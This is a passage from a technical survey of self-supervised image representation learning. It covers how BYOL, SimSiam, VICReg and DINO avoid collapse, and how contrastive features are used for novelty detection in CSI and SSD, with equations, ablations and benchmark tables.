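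These scores are no longer the best, but researchers still use BYOL's frozen features. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (David and Weinshall, 2026) uses BYOL as its main encoder for learning from very few labels, and reaches 39.2% accuracy with one labelled image for each of CIFAR-100's 100 classes.

### The puzzle of the constant output

Collapse would bring BYOL's loss to zero, and BYOL has no negative examples to penalise collapse, so it is not obvious why training doesn't lead to it.

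Grill and colleagues pointed out that BYOL doesn't minimise its loss over both sets of weights, because the target network follows the online network whether or not that lowers the loss. They suspected that no single loss exists that the two networks jointly descend, so there is no general reason to expect them to settle at a minimum of BYOL's loss.

Bootstrap Your Own Latent also gives an argument for why the predictor may help prevent collapse to a constant z. The best possible predictor outputs the average of z′ over all cases with the same z, so the remaining error is the variance of z′ given z. Discarding information from z cannot reduce this variance, and a constant z makes it largest, so training should move away from a constant z. On this account, the moving average helps by changing the target slowly enough for the predictor to stay close to optimal.

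The ablations partly supported this. Without negatives, BYOL scored 72.5% after 300 epochs with both the predictor and the moving-average target, 0.3% without the moving average and 0.2% without the predictor. But when the predictor learned faster, BYOL scored 66.5% without the moving average.

Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, raises a different objection to prediction by averaging. When one view is compatible with several quite different targets, their average may resemble none of them.

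### Does batch normalisation supply hidden negatives?

*Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020), a blog post from the AI company Imbue, offered another explanation two months after BYOL was published. Imbue's researchers had forgotten to put batch normalisation in the projection head and predictor, and their version of BYOL learned nothing.

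They then varied the normalisation, training a small ResNet on STL-10 for ten epochs. An untrained network scored 28.8%. BYOL scored 57.7% with batch normalisation in both small networks, 28.3% with no normalisation in either, and 29.4% with layer normalisation, which rescales each image's numbers without using other images. Without normalisation, the network had clearly collapsed, as embeddings after the head had a similarity of 0.9999 whether they came from the same image or from different ones. With batch normalisation, the average similarity was 0.88 for the same image and 0.27 for different ones.

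Imbue concluded that batch normalisation introduces contrast indirectly. Because it rescales each number using the whole batch, the images in a batch cannot all have the same output. In effect, the network compares each image with the average image. But Imbue also found that batch normalisation in the encoder alone eventually worked, and that even without any batch normalisation, weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) or a different optimiser let the network learn something.

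The BYOL team replied in October 2020 with *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (Richemond, Grill and colleagues). They confirmed that a ResNet-50 without any batch normalisation scored 0.1% on ImageNet. They then ran one batch through a normalised network before training, used the batch's statistics to set the starting scale and offset of each layer, and removed the normalisation. This version scored 65.7%. It never compared different images during training, so hidden negatives cannot explain why it avoided collapse.

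A second version closed most of the remaining gap. It combined group normalisation, which uses only one image at a time, with a rescaling of the network's weights, and scored 73.9% against the original's 74.3%. Richemond and colleagues therefore think that batch normalisation mainly makes up for poor starting weights, which hurt BYOL more than other methods because it produces its own targets. Their results show that BYOL doesn't need batch statistics, although Imbue was right that removing them carelessly causes collapse.

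### SimSiam and the stopped gradient

In November 2020 Chen and He tested whether the moving average could also be removed. In their method, SimSiam, both views go through the same encoder and head, and one view also goes through a predictor. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) notes that BYOL's update reduces to this case when m = 0 and both networks start from the same weights.

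Removing the predictor caused collapse, just as removing the stop-gradient had. When the loss uses both orders of the views and there is no predictor, the gradients from its two halves add up to half the gradient of the ordinary loss. The stop-gradient therefore only halves the gradient and can't prevent collapse. Fixing the predictor at random weights also failed, with 1.5% accuracy, but this was not collapse because the loss stayed high. Removing batch normalisation from the head and predictor lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 34.6% without causing collapse.

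Chen and He suggested that SimSiam alternates between improving the encoder while holding a stored target for each image fixed, and recomputing the targets with the improved encoder. Ideally, each target would be the average embedding over all possible views of the image. SimSiam uses only one view, but the predictor may compensate by learning to output the average. To test this, Chen and He replaced the predictor with a running average of each image's past embeddings. This version scored 55.0%, whereas removing the predictor without a replacement had failed completely. They stressed that their account describes what SimSiam may be optimising, and does not explain why it avoids collapse.

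The moving average still helps accuracy. In Chen and He's own runs, SimSiam reached 68.1% and BYOL 66.5% after 100 epochs, but after 800 epochs BYOL reached 74.3% and SimSiam 71.3%. The two methods also differ in batch size and other settings, so the moving average may not account for the whole gap.

### A linear model of the training dynamics

In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) studied a version of BYOL simple enough to solve, in which the encoder and predictor are single matrices and the loss is a plain squared distance. They proved that without the stop-gradient, the encoder's weights shrink to zero if a mild condition holds throughout training.

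With the stop-gradient, they found that the predictor gradually lines up with the directions in which the encoder's output varies. Each direction then evolves on its own. Let p be the predictor's strength along one direction, which weight decay ties to the encoder's strength there. It changes at the rate

dp/dt = p² [r − (1 + σ²)p] − λp

where r is the size of the target's weights relative to the online network's, σ² is the variance that the augmentations add, and λ is the strength of weight decay. Take r = 1, σ² = 1 and λ = 0.08. The rate is then zero at p = 0, 0.1 and 0.4. A direction that starts below 0.1 shrinks to nothing, while one that starts above 0.1 settles at 0.4. If λ is greater than 0.125, every direction collapses.

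The constant output is a stable solution in this model, and training avoids it by starting far enough away. This fits the BYOL paper's finding about starting weights. Collapse can also be partial in this model, because some directions may start above the threshold and others below it. When Tian and colleagues trained BYOL on STL-10, some directions grew while others shrank towards zero. In the linear model, a collapsed direction gives zero for every input, so it cannot help detect unfamiliar inputs.

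The moving average also affects training in this model. Early on, the online weights grow quickly and the target lags behind, so r is small and the predictor is pulled toward a small value. That value rises as the target catches up. This keeps the predictor aligned with the encoder, though a very slow average also slows training and can trap more directions near zero.

A linear predictor restricted to symmetric matrices scored 75.1% on STL-10 with the moving average and 36.6% without it. The theory implied that applying weight decay to the predictor alone would fix this drop, and doing so raised the score to 71.1%.

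The same experiments weakened the idea that the predictor should always be as good as possible. Computing the best linear predictor directly at every step gave an accuracy of 40.7%, compared with about 75% for a predictor trained in the normal way. If the predictor alone can minimize the loss, nothing pushes the encoder to improve. Setting the predictor's strength in each direction to roughly the square root of the variance there, as the paper's theory suggests, worked better. On ImageNet this scored 72.4%, against 72.5% for BYOL's usual predictor and 69.9% for a trained linear one. *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision* (2021) simplified the rule by copying the correlation matrix of the encoder's outputs into the predictor, and did better still on small images.

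Real networks are not linear, and most are trained with cosine similarity. *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL* extends the analysis to cosine similarity and finds that both it and the Euclidean loss implicitly maintain the variance of the embeddings, through different dynamics. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) attributes SimSiam's success to a part of the gradient that pushes embeddings away from their common centre. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) argues that because one network lags behind the other, some training signal remains even close to collapse.

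This kind of training needs neither negative pairs nor batch statistics, and it can avoid collapse without a moving average. The stop-gradient is essential in BYOL and SimSiam, and so is the predictor unless something else replaces it. There is still no general proof that a deep network trained this way will avoid collapse, and success depends on the starting weights, weight decay and learning rates.

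### Explicit penalties in Barlow Twins and VICReg

A different line of work adds a penalty for collapse to the loss. These methods need no negatives, stop-gradient or moving average.

Barlow Twins (2021) measures the correlation, across a batch of images, between each feature (one number in the embedding after the head) in one view and each feature in the other view. The loss pushes the table of correlations towards 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. A 1 on the diagonal means that a feature varies across images in the same way in both views, which a constant feature cannot do. The zeros stop features from duplicating one another.

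VICReg, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularization, separates these goals into three terms. In the notation of Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, a batch has N images and D features, and z_ij is feature j of image i. The invariance term pulls the two views together:

s = (1/ND) Σ_i ‖z_i − z′_i‖²

The variance term keeps every feature from becoming constant:

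v = (1/D) Σ_j max(0, 1 − √(Var_j + ε))

Here Var_j is the variance of feature j over the batch and ε is a small constant, 0.0001 by default. The penalty is zero once the standard deviation reaches 1. The covariance term is the average squared covariance between different features, so it discourages them from carrying the same information. The total loss is the invariance term plus weighted variance and covariance terms for each view.

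The VICReg paper argues that the variance term must use the standard deviation, because the gradient of a penalty on the variance itself would fade as features shrink. For an image one standard deviation from the mean, a variance penalty pushes outwards with a strength proportional to 2 × the standard deviation, while VICReg's penalty pushes with a nearly constant strength of 1. The two are equal at a standard deviation of 0.5, but at 0.05 VICReg's push is about ten times as strong.

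Dizayee tested both versions with a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, using three random seeds for each setting. At the default weight, both scored about 89.5%. As he reduced the weight of the term, the variance version collapsed between 0.4 and 0.35, and the standard-deviation version between 0.01 and 0.003. VICReg's choice, the standard deviation, therefore tolerates a weight 35 to 130 times lower, though the variance version also works at ordinary settings. The exact thresholds apply to this one set-up, and the lower one rose about tenfold in a run with ε a hundred times larger.

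Runs just above a threshold were indistinguishable from collapsing ones for the first 35 to 50 epochs, so stopping a seemingly collapsed run early can be a mistake. Collapsed runs scored 16–23%, above the 10% expected from guessing, because tiny differences between embeddings remained. A more recent penalty, SIGReg, pushes the whole distribution of embeddings towards a Gaussian.

### Self-distillation, from DINO to DINOv3

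In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. In self-distillation, the teacher is a moving average of the student, much like BYOL's target network. Facebook's AI lab introduced the best-known version, DINO, in 2021.

DINO has no predictor. Each network ends in a long list of scores, typically 65,536, which a softmax turns into probabilities over as many made-up categories. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising the cross-entropy

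L = −Σ_k P_teacher(k) log P_student(k)

The teacher receives only large crops of the image, while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to use part of an object to predict the teacher's output for a larger crop. As in BYOL, the gradient updates only the student.

DINO prevents collapse with two operations on the teacher's scores. Centring subtracts a running average of the scores, so that no category can dominate for every image. On its own, centring would favour equal probabilities for every image, which is also a constant output. Sharpening counters this with a low temperature. If two categories score 0.2 and 0, a temperature of 0.1 gives the first a probability of 88%, and a temperature of 0.04 gives it 99%. Sharpening alone would let one category dominate, so DINO needs both.

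DINOv2 (2023) scaled the approach to 142 million selected images and encoders of up to 1.1 billion parameters. It added a task in which the student receives an image with some patches hidden and predicts the teacher's output for those patches. This trains features for parts of an image as well as for the whole. The smaller published models were distilled from the largest one.

DINOv3 (2025) scaled training to about 1.7 billion images and 7 billion parameters. Long training at this scale kept improving the features of whole images but damaged the features of individual patches. To prevent this, DINOv3 adds a penalty that keeps the similarities between patches close to those from an earlier stage of training.

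### A comparison on small datasets in 2026

The published results for these methods mostly come from large datasets, so they are weak evidence about which objective suits a few thousand images. Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a small vision transformer from scratch on ten collections of medical images, such as blood cells and chest X-rays. They trained for 100 epochs in each run and averaged the results over batch sizes from 2 to 64.

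They also tested two "out-of-batch" methods of their own. Twice per epoch, these methods embed the whole training set and compute a well-spread target position for each image. Training then pulls each embedding towards its stored target, so the spread no longer depends on which images share a batch. One method spreads the targets over a sphere, as contrastive learning does, and the other spreads them in a Gaussian, as SIGReg does.

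The table gives linear-probe accuracy, with every class counting equally, averaged over the ten datasets. SwAV assigns views of an image to clusters and predicts one view's cluster from the other view.

| Method | 500 training images | 5,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, out-of-batch | 63.1% | 80.2% |
| SIGReg, out-of-batch | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| SIGReg | 61.7% | 72.4% |
| VICReg | 61.9% | 69.0% |
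| SimCLR | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| BYOL | 56.9% | 65.0% |
| MoCo v2 | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| SwAV | 58.3% | 63.8% |
| DINO | 55.0% | 57.1% |

BYOL was slightly ahead of SimCLR with 500 images and about 4 points behind with 5,000. The methods with explicit penalties did better than both with 500 images. DINO came last at both sizes and gained only 2 points from ten times as much data.

The set-up favours some methods over others. A batch of 2 gives SimCLR only one other image to contrast with, and Almpanakis and Kreshuk expected their own methods to do best with small batches. All methods used the same learning rate and short training, which may especially disadvantage DINO.

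Models pretrained on far more data scored higher than DINO. On the blood-cell images, the smallest DINOv2 model scored 92.0% with frozen features and a vote of the five nearest neighbours, before any training on medical images. DINO trained from scratch on 5,000 such images scored 80.9% with a linear probe. The gap is large, although the tests differ. Larger pretrained models were not reliably better on these unfamiliar images. On one set of abdominal CT scans, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 81.2% for the smallest model (22 million parameters) to 74.1% for the largest (1.1 billion).

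## CSI, a novelty detector built on SimCLR

*CSI*, short for "contrasting shifted instances" (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), was among the first papers to detect unfamiliar inputs using contrastive features and no labels. The method trains SimCLR as usual, except that a rotated copy of an image counts as a negative, so the network learns to distinguish rotations instead of ignoring them. This raised detection scores well above those of earlier methods, although none of the unfamiliar test images were rotated.

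### One-class detection and rotation prediction

Much of the evidence comes from one-class detection. The tester picks one class of a labelled dataset as the familiar one, trains the detector only on images of that class, and checks whether it can separate new images of the class from images of all the others. If the class is dogs in CIFAR-10, the detector trains on 5,000 photographs of dogs and then has to tell 1,000 new ones from 9,000 photographs of the other nine classes, such as cats and trucks. The tester repeats this near-OOD test for each class and averages the AUROCs.

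Early methods did badly. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, scored 58.8% on raw pixels. Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar images close to a single point, scored 64.8%.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, did much better by predicting rotations. They rotated each training image by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and trained a network to predict the angle. To score a new image, they rotated it all four ways and added up the probabilities the network gave to the correct angles. The sum tends to be lower for unfamiliar objects. They chose this task because it requires some knowledge of shape. For example, a zebra's stripes alone don't show whether it is upside down.

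Rotation prediction scored 83.3% on one-class CIFAR-10. When the network also had to predict whether the image had been shifted eight pixels up, down, left or right, the score rose to 90.1%, the best result before CSI. This beat the 87.3% scored by a network trained to separate the familiar class from a large, varied collection of other images.

### Plain SimCLR as a detector

Tack and colleagues found that ordinary SimCLR features already detect novelty fairly well with a simple score:

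s_con(x) = max_m sim(z(x_m), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖

Here z(x) is the embedding after the projection head, before it is scaled to length one, and the x_m are the training images. The first factor is the cosine similarity between the new image and its closest training image, and the second is the norm of the new image's embedding. An image with a closest similarity of 0.9 and a norm of 20 scores 18. An image with a similarity of 0.8 and a norm of 15 scores 12, so it seems less familiar.

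SimCLR's loss depends only on the directions of embeddings, so it's surprising that their norms help detect novel inputs. Familiar images still end up with longer embeddings, for reasons a later section covers.

With this score, plain SimCLR reached 87.9% on one-class CIFAR-10, close to the 88.6% that rotation prediction scored when Tack and colleagues re-ran it with the same ResNet-18 network.

The appendix to *CSI* tests the two factors separately, using the final CSI model. On CIFAR-10, similarity alone scored 90.1%, the norm alone 92.7%, and their product 93.3%. The gap between the two factors was wider on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes, where similarity scored 83.2%, the norm 88.6% and the product 89.3%. So most of the signal came from the length of the embedding, which can be measured without comparing the image to any training image.

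### Rotated copies as negatives

Chen and colleagues had found that rotation makes a poor addition to SimCLR's recipe for views, because features that ignore it are less useful for classification. Tack and colleagues used it the other way round. They call a change that moves an image away from the training distribution a shifting transformation, and write S for a set of K such transformations, including the one that leaves the image alone. In the main experiments, S contains the four rotations. The new loss is

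L_con-SI = L_SimCLR( ∪_S B_S ), where B_S = { S(x_i) }

CSI makes K copies of the batch, one for each transformation, and runs SimCLR on all of them together, treating each copy of an image as a separate image. With 128 images and four rotations, there are 512 rotated copies and 1,024 views. Each view has one positive, which is the other view of the same image at the same rotation, and 1,022 negatives. Six of the negatives are views of the same image at other rotations. These should be particularly hard negatives, because they show the same object in the same colours.

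CSI adds a second task, adapted from the rotation-prediction work. A single linear layer on the embedding before the projection head predicts which transformation produced each view:

L_cls-SI = average of −log p(S | view of S(x))

The full loss is L_con-SI + λ · L_cls-SI, with λ = 1 in all experiments.

The detection score also has two parts. The contrastive part applies s_con to each rotated version of the new image and compares it with training images rotated in the same way:

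s_con-SI(x) = Σ_S λ_S · s_con( S(x); {S(x_m)} )

The weight λ_S is one divided by the average norm of the training embeddings at that rotation, so that no rotation dominates the sum. The other part is the output of the rotation layer for the correct answer:

s_cls-SI(x) = Σ_S λ′_S · W_S f(S(x))

W_S is the layer's row of weights for transformation S, f is the encoder, and λ′_S is a similar balancing weight. The CSI score is s_con-SI + s_cls-SI, averaged over 40 random views.

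CSI needs a lot of computation at test time, because 40 views at each of four rotations take 160 passes through the network per image. Using four random views instead of 40 lowered the score on one-class CIFAR-10 to 92.2%. CSI can shorten the search for the nearest training image by replacing the training embeddings with cluster centres. With 1% as many centres as training images, the score was 94.2%, against 94.3% with the whole training set.

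### What CSI achieved in 2020

CSI raised the best score from 90.1% to 94.3% on one-class CIFAR-10, from 79.8% to 89.6% on CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broader classes, and from 85.7% to 91.6% on ImageNet-30.

Scores vary widely between pairs of classes, which the averages don't show. A model trained on cats scored 67.0% when the unfamiliar images were dogs, while one trained on dogs scored 90.3% against cats. Trucks and cars show the same asymmetry. A model trained on trucks scored 72.3% against cars, while one trained on cars scored 95.0% against trucks.

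Tack and colleagues also trained CSI on all of CIFAR-10 without labels and tested it on other datasets. Against CIFAR-100 it scored 89.3%, while an ordinary classifier trained with labels, using its highest class probability as the familiarity score, reached 86.2%. On the house numbers of SVHN, CSI scored 99.8% and the classifier 89.4%. Models that estimate an image's likelihood directly from its pixels had done badly on SVHN. One of them, PixelCNN++, scored 8.3%, so it nearly always rated the house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10's own test images.

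The classifier is a weak baseline, though, since it uses the simplest possible score and a single pass. With ImageNet-30 as the reference, CSI trained without labels beat it on five of eight unfamiliar datasets but did clearly worse on photographs of places (78.2% against 90.5%) and pets (84.9% against 95.0%).

To see what each part of the loss contributes, they trained versions of the network on one-class CIFAR-10 and used the matching score for each:

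| Training loss | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain SimCLR | 87.9% |
| Rotation classifier only | 88.6% |
| SimCLR with rotated copies as negatives | 91.6% |
| Both (CSI) | 94.3% |

Contrastive training made the rotation classifier a better detector. The rotation layer's score alone reached 93.8% when the network trained with both losses, about 5 points higher than when the network trained only to classify rotations.

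CSI detects novel inputs better than SimCLR without having generally better features. When both networks were trained on all of CIFAR-10, a linear probe separated the ten known classes with 90.48% accuracy on SimCLR's features and 90.19% on CSI's, so probe accuracy would not have shown which network is the better detector.

### Test sets that were too easy

While testing CSI, Tack and colleagues found that a faulty resizing step had left artificial noise in two popular sets of out-of-distribution images. Liang and colleagues had released these sets, which are shrunken versions of ImageNet photographs and of LSUN, a collection of scenes, for testing detectors trained on CIFAR.

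To show how much this matters, they built a detector with no neural network. It measures the total variation of an image, which is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ_{neighbours i, j} ‖x_i − x_j‖²

The detector then takes the absolute difference between this number and its average over the training images. With CIFAR-10 as the reference, it scored 95.7% on the old LSUN set and 90.5% on the old ImageNet set. A detector can therefore get a high score on these sets just by reacting to rough pixels.

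The CSI paper introduced correctly resized replacements for the LSUN and ImageNet sets, on which the pixel detector fell to 44.1% and 52.8%. CSI also fell, from 97.2% to 90.3% on LSUN and from 97.4% to 93.3% on ImageNet, while the best rotation-prediction method fell from 91.3% to 80.9% and from 93.0% to 86.7%. Some of the drop on ImageNet may be due to the new set using different classes. Still, results on the old sets are weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects, and papers from before 2020 often relied on those sets.

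### The augmentations decide which differences matter

In other experiments, Tack and colleagues added one transformation at a time to SimCLR, either as a positive (training the network to ignore it) or as a negative (training the network to detect it). They also measured how easily plain SimCLR could distinguish transformed images from untouched ones. All figures are for one-class CIFAR-10, where plain SimCLR scores 87.9%.

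| Transformation | How detectable it already is | Added as a positive | Added as a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffling the image's parts | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Blanking out a square | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Edge filter | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

Every transformation helped when used as a negative, and all but blur clearly hurt when used as a positive. For rotation, the difference between the two uses was almost 18 points. Rotation and shuffling, the transformations that were already easiest to detect with SimCLR, were the most useful negatives. This suggests a way to choose a transformation with little compute before training the full model.

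Removing one of the original augmentations lowered the score more. It was 78.8% without colour distortion, 78.4% without random greyscale, and 55.7% without cropping, which is not far above chance. Two uncropped views of a photograph have the same layout, so the network can probably match them by layout without learning much about the object.

The researcher's choice of positives and negatives shapes which inputs a contrastive detector treats as unfamiliar, and that choice is made before the network has seen any unfamiliar input. The effect is indirect. Training CSI to recognise rotation improved its detection of other classes, even though the test images were upright. Presumably the network needs features that describe an object's shape to recognise rotation, and the same features help to separate a horse from a deer.

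These results depend on the images having a right way up. A NeurIPS reviewer of *CSI* (2020) doubted that rotation would be enough outside well-curated datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Tack and colleagues give textures as a counterexample. A photograph of woven cloth or gravel looks equally normal at any angle, so a loss that pushes its rotated copies apart trains the network to find a difference that isn't there. With a texture dataset as the familiar data and ImageNet-30 as the unfamiliar data, CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR. Replacing rotation with Gaussian noise, which does change a texture, helped. Tack and colleagues note that steel surfaces, textiles and aerial photographs, which are common in practical inspection work, also look normal at any angle.

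The same dependence appears in detecting factory defects. *Discovering Anomalous Data with Self-Supervised Learning* (Li and Sohn, 2021) describes tests on MVTec, a set of photographs of products and materials, some with small flaws. Contrastive learning with rotated copies as negatives scored 86.5%. CutPaste, which trains a network to recognise images in which a small patch has been cut out and pasted elsewhere in the same image, scored 95.2%. This task teaches the network to notice local irregularities, and a scratch or a broken thread is much more like a misplaced patch than like a rotation.

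### The objection from uniformity

Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, argue that contrastive learning is in principle poorly suited to one-class detection. The loss pushes every image away from every other, but in a one-class problem all the images belong to the same class, and detection works better when they are close together. The even spread that the loss encourages would also put every unfamiliar input near a familiar one.

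Their experiments partly support this. They trained SimCLR-style networks on CIFAR-10 classes with batches of 8 to 512 images. Larger batches made the embeddings after the head more evenly spread, and detection from these embeddings was only slightly better than guessing.

This seems to contradict the 87.9% that Tack and colleagues got from the same embedding with batches of 512. One likely reason is that Sohn and colleagues scaled every embedding to length one, which discards the norm that the CSI score uses. The detectors and training settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

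Sohn and colleagues propose several remedies:

- **Use the embedding before the projection head.** It kept improving as they made the head deeper, while the embedding after the head got worse.
- **Use smaller batches.** Batches of 32 images worked best for detection. Below 16, the network no longer learned useful features.
- **Add transformed copies as separate images.** This is essentially CSI's change to the loss, which they developed at the same time. The copies take up part of the sphere, which leaves less of it for the familiar images.

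With the first two remedies, contrastive learning scored 89.0% on one-class CIFAR-10. Rotated copies raised the score to 92.5%, and rotations combined with mirror images raised it to 93.7%, with a single pass per test image.

They disagree with Tack and colleagues about why the copies help. Tack and colleagues argue that a rotated image stands in for an unfamiliar one. But mirror images of CIFAR photographs look normal, and adding only these as separate images still gave 90.7%. This supports the explanation based on how the embeddings spread, at least for part of the gain. Rotation helps more than mirroring, so both explanations may be partly right.

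They also question using the rotation classifier as the detector. They took a network trained by rotation prediction and replaced its built-in score with a density estimate, which rates an image as familiar if many training embeddings lie near its own. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. On a harder task, in which faces without glasses were familiar and faces with glasses were unfamiliar, it rose from 51.4% to 77.4%. The features contained information about glasses that the rotation classifier's output did not reflect.

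### Long training, and detectors built on BYOL and SimSiam

If the even spread harms detection, the harm should grow during training. In *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)*, Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training SimCLR for thousands of epochs on single CIFAR-10 classes and averaging the results over four classes. Detection peaked within a few hundred epochs and then declined considerably. Linear-probe accuracy peaked at about the same time but then stayed almost level.

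To track the spread of the embeddings, they fitted a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. Its density is proportional to exp(κ μ · z), where μ is the average direction and κ measures how tightly the points gather around it. At κ = 0 the points are spread evenly. For SimCLR, κ fell steadily throughout training for both familiar and unfamiliar images. For SimSiam, which uses no negatives, κ fell much more slowly, and the detection score stayed nearly constant after its peak.

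Yousef and colleagues' own remedy is to scale the embedding to length one before it enters the projection head, so that the network can lower its loss only by changing the embedding's direction. For BYOL and SimSiam, they also normalise the head's output in a way that lets the training signal through. These changes don't need rotated copies, so they make no assumption about which way up an image should be.

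The methods were tested on one-class CIFAR-10, first with clean training data and then with images of other classes mixed in at a ratio of 10%. The second test is closer to practice, where nobody has checked every training image.

| Method | Clean data | 10% unfamiliar images mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| SimCLR, normalised | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| SimCLR with rotated negatives | 90.7% | 79.6% |
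| SimCLR with rotated negatives, normalised | 92.9% | 83.9% |
| BYOL | 88.5% | 82.9% |
| BYOL, normalised | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| SimSiam | 89.5% | 83.2% |
| SimSiam, normalised | 91.7% | 86.3% |
| CSI, 160 passes per image | 94.3% | 84.5% |

Without modifications, BYOL and SimSiam were slightly better than SimCLR on clean data and about 17 points better on polluted data. CSI was the best on clean data, but normalised SimSiam beat it on polluted data with one pass per image. Adding scores from several layers of the network, still in one pass, brought normalised SimSiam to 92.5% on clean data and 88.5% on polluted data.

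SimCLR trained for 500 epochs and the other two methods for 4,000, but SimCLR would have had to stop early anyway. Needing to stop early is a practical weakness, because a developer with no unfamiliar images can't tell when detection has peaked, even with a linear probe.

### How the scores compare with those of 2025 and 2026

CSI trains from scratch on a few thousand images. Newer detectors often start from a network pretrained on a large outside dataset, which works better on CIFAR-10. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) tested a method that adapts a pretrained network with a modified contrastive loss. With a ResNet-152, 25 epochs of training and a temperature of 0.25, it scored 97.0% for airplanes and 94.3% for cats, compared with CSI's 90.0% and 86.4%. The comparison is rough because the 2025 paper describes a set-up with one unfamiliar class and nine familiar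 ones, the reverse of CSI's.

Pretraining does not always help. In Yousef and colleagues' one-class test on SVHN, where one digit is familiar and the other nine are not, pretrained networks scored between 61% and 70%. They included a network pretrained on a billion images and one adapted with the kind of method tested in 2025. Normalised SimSiam, trained from scratch on the digits, scored 94.9%. ImageNet features work well for distinguishing objects such as cats and trucks, but apparently not for distinguishing digits.

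One-class CIFAR tests are still used. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares a new loss with SimCLR's and with a supervised contrastive loss that uses rotations. It reports each class separately because a strong average can hide uneven results. CSI's scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 86.4% for cats to 99.1% for cars.

*Testing the Test* (2026) found far greater unevenness with nine familiar classes and one unfamiliar class. Standard detectors applied to raw CIFAR-10 pixels scored above chance for some unfamiliar classes and below chance for others, meaning they tended to rate some new classes as more familiar than the training classes. These detectors did not use contrastive features, so CSI may not fail in the same way, but a detector's score in such a test can depend heavily on which class is left out.

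## SSD and other distance scores on unlabelled features

CSI scores an image by its similarity to the nearest training image and by the length of its embedding. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) keeps SimCLR's training unchanged, discards the length, and measures distance differently. The detector, also called SSD, needs only unlabelled familiar images and one pass through the network per test image.

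### Distance in units of spread

SSD trains an encoder with SimCLR's loss on the familiar images and then embeds all of them, using the embedding before the projection head scaled to length one. It groups these embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. For each cluster m, it computes the mean μ_m and the covariance matrix Σ_m, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A new image with embedding z gets the score

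s(x) = min_m (z − μ_m)ᵀ Σ_m⁻¹ (z − μ_m)

The expression after "min" is the squared Mahalanobis distance from z to cluster m, which measures distance in units of the cluster's spread in each direction. The score is this squared distance for the nearest cluster, and a high score marks the image as unfamiliar.

Suppose one cluster is centred at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 horizontally, 0.25 vertically and no correlation between the two. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the centre, but their scores are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the centre, which is unremarkable, and the second is four. When features are correlated, the formula divides squared distances by variances along the principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated.

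Sehwag and colleagues checked how well each principal direction alone separated CIFAR-10, the familiar data, from CIFAR-100. The directions with the most variance separated them worst, yet they contribute most to Euclidean distance. Dividing each direction's squared distance by its variance corrects for this.

In practice, SSD uses a single cluster because more clusters hurt detection with features from the network's last block, which gave the best results. More clusters did help with features from earlier blocks. With one cluster, the score is the distance from the average of all the training features. This works only if the features are unevenly spread. If they covered the sphere evenly, the variance would be the same in every direction and every input would get the same score.

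Clustering images during training and pulling together those in the same cluster has not changed detection much either. In *Cluster-aware Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Out-of-distribution Detection*, Chen, Gui and Fan (2023) raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 90.5% with plain SimCLR to 91.2%.

### SSD's results, and what labels add

Sehwag and colleagues also built SSD+, which uses labels. It replaces SimCLR's loss with the supervised contrastive loss, which treats all images of the same class in a batch as positives. They compared it with an earlier detector from *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020), which adds a contrastive loss to an ordinary classification loss. The table gives AUROCs, with the familiar dataset first.

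| Detector | Uses labels | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | No | 97.9% | 81.2% | 94.4% | 50.1% |
| SSD | No | 99.6% | 90.6% | 94.9% | 69.6% |
| Classifier's highest probability | Yes | 95.9% | 89.8% | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| Winkens and colleagues | Yes | 99.5% | 92.9% | 95.6% | 78.3% |
| SSD+ | Yes | 99.9% | 93.4% | 98.2% | 78.3% |

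Without labels, SSD nearly matched the best supervised detectors on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and came within 3 points of them on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Labels helped most when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar data, but much of that gain came from changing the score. SSD+ reached about 72% with Mahalanobis distance and 78.3% with class probabilities from a small classifier on top of its features.

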